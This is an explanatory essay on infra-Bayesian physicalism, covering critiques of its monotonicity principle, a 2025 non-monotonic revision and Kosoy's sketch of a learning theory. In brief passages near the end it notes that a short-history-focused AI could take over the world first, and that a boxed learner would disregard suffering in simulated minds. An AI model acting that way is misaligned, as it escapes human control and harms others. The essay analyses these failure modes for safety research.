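In his other example, the AI has already simulated all the ordinary pleasures, so repeating them adds no value. It has not yet simulated the joy of rescuing somebody from a torture chamber. Because that joy would be new and valuable, and the rule assigns no negative value to the torture, the AI builds the chamber. The same reasoning would apply to a sadist's pleasure.

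Matolcsi saw a possible repair: treat the whole scene as one computation and give it no value. The monotonicity principle permits this. The rescuer's joy can't occur without the victim, so the loss for the complete scene can equal the loss for an empty world. The AI would then have no reason to stage the scene, but also no reason to stop anyone else from staging it. A programmer would also have to anticipate every such scene, and Matolcsi did not trust anyone to do that.

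A commenter on Matolcsi's April argument thought discounting copies was the mistake, because it builds curiosity into an agent's final goals. Such an agent would create the best possible lives first. Once it ran out of lives that were different enough to count, it would create slightly worse ones, and so on down to lives of neutral value. Matolcsi replied that he would prefer this to a universe tiled with copies of one ideal being. He acknowledged that some people might suffer so that others could have new experiences, but guessed that a large enough penalty for suffering would prevent lives that were very bad overall. An agent bound by the monotonicity principle can't have such a penalty, so the commenter's worry is much more serious for that agent.

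In his review, Matolcsi called physicalism a failed framework, although he thought its questions were important and some of its ideas interesting. He would prefer a paperclip maximizer that killed everybody to an agent that couldn't conceive of anything worse than non-existence. He thought the theory also failed as advice to people about how to weigh simple hypotheses and the evidence of their own existence. He already considered some experiences worse than nothing, and he thought he shouldn't have to give up those values to answer a question about Occam's razor. This second objection is arguably harder to answer, because it doesn't depend on what anyone builds.

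Matolcsi advised newcomers to look for their own account of these questions, preferably without infra-Bayesianism, since he blamed the principle mostly on infra-Bayesian ways of thinking. Such an account would probably avoid the principle, but a Bayesian one would need a different test for whether a program is running, because Kosoy and Appel's test depends on Knightian uncertainty.

A reader of the review suggested that the theory might work if it described only agents' capabilities, not their values. But *g*, the measure of intelligence, is defined relative to a loss, so the problem would reappear as soon as anyone used *g* to work out what a person wants.

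### Pessimism measured from a neutral state

Some critics accept that an agent should be pessimistic but object to how far the pessimism goes. Dearnaley (2023), in *Is Infra-Bayesianism Applicable to Value Learning*, defends caution because an agent that chooses the option that looks best tends to pick one it has overrated. People have also arranged most of their surroundings to suit themselves, so random changes usually make things worse. Randomness pushes the world towards a disordered equilibrium, which is usually bad for people.

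But some states are worse than the equilibrium. On a quiz with five options per question, random guessing scores 20 per cent on average. A student who deliberately picks wrong answers scores zero, and replacing half of those answers with random guesses would raise the expected score to 10 per cent. Dearnaley's other example is a minefield left over from a war, which is worse than a wasteland. In a world designed to produce misery, disrupting the machinery would probably help, but an agent that expects every unknown to turn out as badly as possible would see no benefit in doing so.

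A commenter on Matolcsi's argument proposed a remedy called meso-Bayesianism. It sets the value of the equilibrium state to zero and has Murphy push the outcome towards zero from above or below, instead of towards the worst possible state. Murphy would then hinder a torturer as much as a benefactor. The commenter did not know how this would affect the framework's proofs.

Taken literally, the proposal does not make the agent refuse the ice cream deal. If unobserved places may contain anything, good or bad, their contents could exactly cancel whatever the agent does, so accepting and refusing would both score zero. The agent would refuse only if it assumed that each unobserved place, taken separately, is neutral, because the torture would then add its full 1,000.

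The proposal also gives up protection against disaster. Suppose one act has an expected loss between −1,000 and 1,000, where negative losses are better than neutral, and another has a sure loss of 1. Murphy would push the first act's loss to 0, so the agent would prefer the first act. An ordinary worst-case agent would accept the loss of 1 to avoid risking a loss of 1,000, and guaranteed protection against large losses is the main reason to reason from the worst case.

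A respondent to Dearnaley suggested that the numbers in a worst-case agent's loss function need not make sense to people, as long as they lead to good behaviour. In principle, a programmer could get good behaviour even under the monotonicity principle by penalizing G for each wrong output on each history, but the programmer would already have to know the right action in every situation. The respondent also thought that if an AI is supposed to learn human values and its loss function looks strange even when it is correct, people will find it hard to check what the AI has learned.

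## The 2025 revision that drops the rule

The 2021 post listed as an open problem whether there were interesting ways to avoid the monotonicity principle. Kosoy later added a note to the post saying that such ways seemed to exist, and sketched one in a short forum comment. The comment presumably dates from 2023 or later, because she wrote in her review, about a year after the original post, that every solution she knew still had a strange philosophical drawback. On 2 April 2025 Ogren published *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, which develops the sketch into definitions and proofs.

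### What a hypothesis may claim

The revision first settles which beliefs on elΓ are coherent, whatever physics they came from. A computationalist hypothesis is an ultracontribution Λ on pairs (γ, α) that satisfies two conditions:

- supp Λ ⊆ elΓ, and
- for every function *s* from Γ to Γ, χ (*s* × id)∗ Λ ⊆ Λ.

The first condition, as before, is that γ must belong to α. The second applies the same rewriting as the bridge transform and requires the result to be in Λ. If Λ allows a universe that leaves some program's output open, it must therefore allow every output left open, so an agent can't be sure of a result that nothing in the universe computes.

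The table shows some sets of pairs that a hypothesis about a single one-bit program might allow, with complete Knightian uncertainty within each set.

| Pairs allowed | Meaning | 2021 theory | 2025 theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, {0}) | The output is 0 and the universe runs the program | Yes | Yes |
| (0, {0, 1}) | The output is 0 and the universe does not run the program | No | No |
| (0, {0, 1}), (1, {0, 1}) | The universe does not run the program, and the output could be either | No | Yes |
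| All four | Anything is possible | Yes | Yes |

The revision allows the belief in the third row. That belief was not possible in 2021 because downward closure would have added (0, {0}) and (1, {1}), in which the universe does run the program.

Kosoy had put the change differently in her comment. She treated α as the physical state, so that the physical world consists of a record of which facts about programs it settles. In the 2021 theory, applying the bridge transform to such a belief must return exactly the same belief. Kosoy requires only that the result include the original belief, and it may include more. Ogren proves that this requirement is equivalent to the two conditions above.

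She also gave a rough reading of the requirement in terms of programs. If two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. If the output of one program, P, determines whether the universe runs another, Q, then the universe must run P. Ogren proves a general version of this second claim as Proposition 4. If a machine runs Q exactly when P outputs 0, an α that leaves P's output open leads to a contradiction. That α already fixes whether Q runs, but the second condition lets the agent switch P's output while keeping α. The hypothesis would then have to allow Q to run when P outputs 1, or not to run when P outputs 0, and either contradicts the description of the machine. If P has more than two possible outputs, the universe may have computed only whether P's output is 0.

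Further propositions show that combining computationalist hypotheses in the usual ways produces another computationalist hypothesis. The agent can average finitely many of them with prior probabilities, leave open which of two is correct, or keep only the contributions common to a whole family. According to Kosoy, not all of these operations preserve the 2021 condition. Ogren calls such results weak evidence that the concept is natural. That seems about right, because failing these tests would count heavily against a definition, but many definitions could pass them.

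Kosoy has since renamed the theory formal computational realism, to bring its name closer to the vocabulary of academic philosophy. She says it could even be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it treats a physical theory as meaningless unless it is combined with beliefs about computable mathematics.

### The conservative bridge transform

An agent still has to derive such a belief from physics. Kosoy's new operation, the conservative bridge transform, is based on the assumption that a program does not run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The transform starts from a joint belief Θ about programs and physical states and has five steps.

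1. Apply the 2021 transform, which Ogren calls the liberal bridge transform, to get Br(Θ).
2. Keep only the maximal contributions in Br(Θ). A contribution is maximal if nobody can add weight to it, or move weight from a triple (γ, α, *x*) to a triple (γ, α′, *x*) with a larger α′, without leaving Br(Θ).
3. Add whatever results from changing γ by any function *s* and deleting the weight that falls outside α.
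4. Add all weighted averages of these contributions, and their limit points.
5. Add every smaller contribution.

The second step matters most, because a larger α means that physics determines less. Without the third step, the result might violate the second condition on hypotheses. The last two steps make the result an ultracontribution.

In the lamp example, the lamp is green with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 0 and with probability 0.4 if it outputs 1. The liberal transform capped the probability that the program is unrealized at 0.5 and allowed that the universe certainly runs it. After the second step, the full distribution for each output is as follows.

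| Output | Universe runs the program | Program unrealized, lamp green | Program unrealized, lamp red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 (lamp green) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.5 (lamp red) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

No full distribution in Br(Θ) leaves the program unrealized with probability above 0.5, by the overlap argument. If a full distribution leaves it unrealized with probability below 0.5, some of the weight on {0} or {1} can move to {0, 1} without breaking the rewriting condition, so that distribution isn't maximal. The later steps can mix the two rows of the table but cannot create any other full distribution, because rewriting never adds weight. Every full distribution in the result therefore leaves the program unrealized with probability exactly 0.5.

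The same calculation for all three lamps gives these probabilities that the universe runs the program:

| Lamp | Liberal transform | Conservative transform, full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Green for 0, red for 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green with probability 0.9 for 0 and 0.4 for 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Always green | 0 to 1 | 0 |

The agent can now conclude that the always-green lamp does not run the program.

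The middle row is more complicated than it looks, because the agent's worst case also ranges over incomplete contributions. One of these puts 3/4 on (0, {0}, green), 1/15 on (1, {0, 1}, green) and 1/10 on (1, {0, 1}, red), for a total of 11/12. It belongs to Br(Θ) and is maximal. The rule that swaps the two outputs turns the 1/10 on red into weight on output 0, and since output 0 gives red only a tenth of the time, that uses up the whole probability of 1. If any of the 3/4 moved to (0, {0, 1}, green), the swap would turn it into weight on output 1, for which no probability is left. The limits on the original outputs and on red also prevent any weight from being added.

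So if an agent's loss is 1 when the universe runs this program and 0 otherwise, its worst-case loss is at least 0.75, although every full distribution gives 0.5. The liberal transform would have given 1, so the revision reduces the agent's pessimism about unwelcome programs in such cases but doesn't remove it. In the other two rows of the table, incomplete contributions make no difference.

### The results that support it

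*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows in Proposition 2 that the conservative transform always yields a computationalist hypothesis once the agent drops the physical states. Proposition 3 shows that if the agent already has such a hypothesis, takes α as the physical state and applies the transform again, it gets back exactly the same hypothesis.

The proof is easiest to follow if we imagine that the world contains a record of what it settles. The transform can't give a result in which the world settles less than the record shows, because that result would have to allow a computational universe that the record rules out. It could give a result in which the world settles more, but the second step discards any such result whenever the recorded α passes the test, leaving only the recorded α.

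It follows that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative transform of some joint belief about programs and physics, whereas the liberal transform yields only the downward-closed hypotheses. With the new transform, an agent can hold any belief about running programs, as long as the belief satisfies the two conditions.

The conservative transform never adds a possibility that the liberal one excludes, because rewriting a member of Br(Θ) gives another member. So if the universe certainly runs a program under the liberal transform, it certainly does under the conservative one too. The two differ only in whether an agent may conclude that something is not running.

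Some older results need new proofs. The theory's treatment of quantum mechanics used the monotonicity principle in several places, and Ogren lists a non-monotonic version as a possible line of research.

### Losses the revision permits

In the earlier example, a universe might contain one suffering mind, and the loss is 0.5 if it is empty and 1 if it runs the mind. The 2021 agent assigned both cases a loss of 1. Under the revision, the agent's hypothesis might imply that the physical world depends on the mind's program only if somebody builds a computer to run it. The expected loss is then 0.5 if nobody does, so the agent will give up anything worth less than 0.5 to stop the computer from being built.

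Dropping the rule also gives a selfish agent more freedom in its loss function. For the agent in the greenhouse, the loss could be the number of frosts it has acted on. Suppose the first night is frosty, the second mild and the third frosty. If someone smashes the computer after the second reading, the loss is 1. If the agent goes on to act on the third reading, the loss is 2. Running the agent once more increases the loss, which the old rule did not allow. The new loss function has its own drawback, since the agent would prefer to have its computer smashed before every cold night, even though the plants would still freeze.

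Ogren also points out that the 2021 theory had considered only selfish agents that care about their best-off copy, and that many other rules are now available. For two copies with losses of 0.2 and 0.9, these include:

| Rule | Loss | Effect of never starting the worse-off copy |
|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0.2 | None |
| Average | 0.55 | Falls to 0.2 |
| Worst-off copy | 0.9 | Falls to 0.2 |

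Under the average or worst-off rule, the agent no longer sacrifices a suffering copy for a trivial gain to a happy one. But it would not want anyone to start a copy that is likely to fare worse than the rest, even if its life would be worth living. Any theory that ranks populations of different sizes faces familiar difficulties like these, and the revision lets a programmer choose among them.

An average over the histories in elΓ cannot weight them by their number of copies, because elΓ does not record repeated runs. If nine copies have the same pleasant afternoon, with a loss of 0.2, and a tenth has a bad one, with a loss of 0.9, the average over copies would be 0.27. But elΓ contains only two histories, so the loss is 0.55. The nine copies count separately only if their observations or actions differ.

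### The failure of refinement

The new transform is closely related to the simple repair that Kosoy and Appel rejected in 2021 because it broke refinement. The 2025 version adds a coherent notion of hypothesis and closes the maximal points under rewriting, but it still breaks refinement, as Ogren concedes in a footnote with a very small counterexample.

Suppose there is one program, with output 0 or 1, and one physical state, *x*. A completely ignorant agent allows every contribution on the pairs (0, *x*) and (1, *x*). The triple (0, {0, 1}, *x*) then passes the rewriting condition, because changing the output to 1 gives (1, *x*), which the agent also allows. Since {0, 1} is larger than {0}, the triple (0, {0}, *x*) isn't maximal, and the second step discards it. The agent therefore concludes that the universe does not run the program.

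If the agent narrows its belief to (0, *x*) alone, changing the output to 1 gives a pair that the belief no longer allows. So (0, {0, 1}, *x*) fails, and (0, {0}, *x*) is the largest triple that passes. The agent now concludes that the universe runs the program, which contradicts its earlier conclusion even though its belief has only become more informative.

Refinement by describing the world in finer detail fails too, as the box with the memory chip shows. If the agent describes only the colour of the always-green lamp, it concludes that the program is not running. If it also describes the chip that stores the program's output, it concludes that the program is running. An agent that uses the conservative transform therefore assumes that anything its description omits contains no relevant computation. When it looks at an ordinary brick, it goes from being unable to rule out a hidden computer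 to being certain that there isn't one.

Ogren states that an agent that is completely ignorant of how programs relate to physical states, and so allows every combination of the two, will conclude that physics and computation are entirely unconnected. This holds for any number of programs and states. It is hard to see why someone who knows nothing about the relation should be sure that there is none. The hypothesis normally has no influence on the agent's choices, because a universe where physics and computation are unconnected doesn't run the agent either. But that reason doesn't apply to a hypothesis that connects only the agent's own program to physics.

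The failure also reopens the question of whether two people can agree on which computations the universe runs. Under the 2021 theory, Ben, who has never heard of Ada, leaves open whether anyone has run her test for a prime number. Under the conservative transform, if nothing in his description of the world depends on the test's result, he concludes that nobody has run it, which contradicts Ada. He can avoid this by allowing in his hypothesis that people like Ada might exist, but he has to think of that possibility first.

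### Whether the revision answers the critics

If a revised agent's hypothesis implies that the universe contains no other victims, the agent refuses Matolcsi's ice cream deal, because the torture adds 1,000 to its loss and the ice cream subtracts only 0.01. The revision gets this result while keeping worst-case reasoning, which supports Kosoy's reply that the trouble came from a further assumption about which computations might be running. The revision also answers Matolcsi's complaint that the theory required people to give up their values to reason about Occam's razor, since the theory no longer restricts those values in this way.

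But the revised theory does not require the agent to refuse. The last row of the first table in this section generalizes to a hypothesis that allows every pair in elΓ. This hypothesis satisfies the first condition by definition and the second because rewriting followed by deletion never produces a pair outside elΓ. It is also downward closed, so by Proposition 3.1 of the 2021 post, an agent that held only this hypothesis would act as if its loss were Lmax. The agent would see no objection to creating a suffering mind, because in the worst case the universe is already running that mind.

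Every belief that the 2021 theory could produce is still a computationalist hypothesis in the revision. These beliefs make the agent particularly suspicious that hidden computations are running. The old constraint on what an agent can value has become a question of how much prior probability the agent gives to hidden computations.

If the agent divides its belief between a hypothesis without hidden victims and the one that allows everything, it refuses the deal as long as it gives the first a probability above 1 in 100,000. An agent with a reasonable prior would probably exceed this low threshold. The threshold would be higher if the benefit were greater than an ice cream. For a benefit of 100, it would be 1 in 10.

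No observation can raise that probability. In her comment, Kosoy still thinks the monotonicity principle contains a truth about learning, which is that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one is not. A revised agent can believe that a brick is empty, but its confidence comes from its prior. People are arguably in the same position, since most ignore the idea that electrons contain suffering civilizations even though they have no evidence against it.

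Some of the criticism doesn't depend on the principle. Because elΓ ignores repetition, torturing a second victim whose life is identical to the first one's still adds nothing to the agent's loss. Matolcsi, who doubted that exact copies count in full, may not mind this much, but someone who counts every copy will. The revision also doesn't address Dearnaley's complaint about an agent that expects every unknown to turn out as badly as possible.

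The consequences for AI safety are also mixed. An AI that infers a person's goals from behaviour can now consider that the person wants to prevent misery for its own sake, a goal the old theory could not distinguish from indifference. Two debaters can have exactly opposite goals, because *L* and −*L* are both permissible losses. But an AI that cares only about short histories could still take over the world first and run those histories later, because a loss on elΓ does not depend on when the universe runs a program.

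### What would decide between the two versions

Ogren proposes looking for an axiomatic characterization, a list of properties and a proof that only one bridge transform has them all. It might confirm one of the existing definitions or lead to a better one. Mathematicians often justify definitions this way. Claude Shannon, for example, showed that only one formula, apart from the choice of unit, meets a few natural requirements for a measure of uncertainty.

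Here, though, choosing the axioms would largely repeat the dispute, because a list that includes refinement excludes the conservative transform, and a list that requires every computationalist hypothesis to be reachable excludes the liberal one. An axiomatic proof would clarify what each version amounts to, but choosing between them would also require knowing which properties an agent needs.

Testing Kosoy's conjecture that learning depends on refinement requires a theory of learning for physicalist agents. In *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Ogren calls the lack of such a theory the biggest gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism now that it no longer requires monotonicity. A theory of learning would have to define an agent's regret, which is its extra loss compared with knowing the truth from the start, and prove that regret stays small. Ogren expects such bounds on regret to be essential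 for proving that an AI is safe, and thinks they might also provide a rigorous definition of an agent.

### Kosoy's sketch of a learning theory

In her note on learning what programs output, Kosoy also sketched a definition of such learning. She divides the agent into three modules:

- The Simulator is a general-purpose computer that runs whatever computations it receives and reports the results.
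- The Learner chooses those computations and, at the end, writes a program.
- The Controller is a second computer, connected to the agent's sensors and motors, which runs the Learner's program.

During training, the Learner exchanges messages only with the Simulator and has no access to the outside world. Deployment begins when the Controller starts running the finished program.

Suppose the agent must choose between two bridge designs, and its beliefs about physics imply that the result of a long stress calculation determines which design will stand. The Learner runs the calculation on the Simulator to identify that design, then writes a program that builds it. It has worked out what its existing beliefs about physics imply without learning anything new about physics. Kosoy argues that an agent that learns enough mathematics in this way will approximate ideal planning with those beliefs.

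The agent's beliefs combine a class of hypotheses about what programs output, among which it learns, with a fixed prior about which α goes with each γ. The two must satisfy coherence conditions so that together they form a legitimate hypothesis. Roughly, the agent has learned successfully if its regret shrinks towards zero as the training phase gets longer. Kosoy wants this to hold even conditional on the agent existing, so that an agent can't score well just because most of the universes it considers don't contain it. She does not require the agent to learn anything about programs that never halt.

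The definition allows any loss between 0 and 1 that depends on α and the length of training, even if it is not monotonic, and the coherence conditions do not require downward closure. A proof of a good regret bound in this setting would show that such agents can learn without the properties that Kosoy and Appel kept by rejecting alternatives to monotonicity. If the proof worked only for downward-closed beliefs, their original caution would look justified.

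The note also suggests a way to construct the missing prior. A randomly chosen program can look up outputs in two computational universes, γ and γ′, and must decide whether physics distinguishes between them. It may answer yes only if it has found an output on which they differ. A program that never answers yes describes a universe in which no computations run. The program can also read bits about which the agent has Knightian uncertainty, so a different short program could leave open which computations are running. With such a prior, a hypothesis without hidden victims would probably be about as simple as one that allows them. Even if it were 16 bits longer, its weight would be about 1/65,000 of the other's, which is still enough for the agent to refuse the ice cream deal.

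Learning often requires random choices. Suppose the Learner wants to know how often a plan succeeds across a million simulated cases and checks every thousandth one. A worst-case agent has to consider the hypothesis that the plan succeeds in exactly those cases and fails in all the others. Choosing the cases at random protects against this, but the sample may still be misleading. Suppose the chance of a misleading sample is 1 in 1,000 and the universe runs 10,000 copies of the agent, each with its own random bits. At least one copy will almost certainly be misled, so a loss that depends on the worst-off copy would be high.

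Kosoy's remedy is to judge a policy more leniently by letting the agent replace it with a similar one and add the total variation distance between the two to the loss. For example, if a policy that never draws a misleading sample is at a distance of 0.001, the agent's rare errors add 0.001 to the loss, however many copies there are.

The sketch also departs from the principle that an agent should choose its whole policy in advance. Suppose Omega looks up a distant binary digit of π. If it is 1, Omega asks the player for $100, and if it is 0, Omega pays $10,000 to a player who would have handed over the $100. Someone who doesn't know the digit does better on average by being willing to pay. Kosoy's agent keeps paying if Omega uses a new digit each round, but if Omega reuses the same one, the agent learns it and stops paying. Kosoy thinks this may reconcile planning in advance with learning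 from experience, but she hasn't yet stated exactly when the agent's behaviour matches functional decision theory.

Kosoy's definition of learning ignores the side effects of running computations on the Simulator, including any suffering in the minds it runs, because unlimited experiments would otherwise be too risky. The 2025 revision allows an agent to count such suffering as a loss, but an agent that learned this way would disregard it throughout its training. Kosoy argues that a Learner with no view of the outside world is unlikely to produce anything that knows how to attack other computers, and that the agent could later modify itself to become safer, but neither of these would protect the simulated minds.
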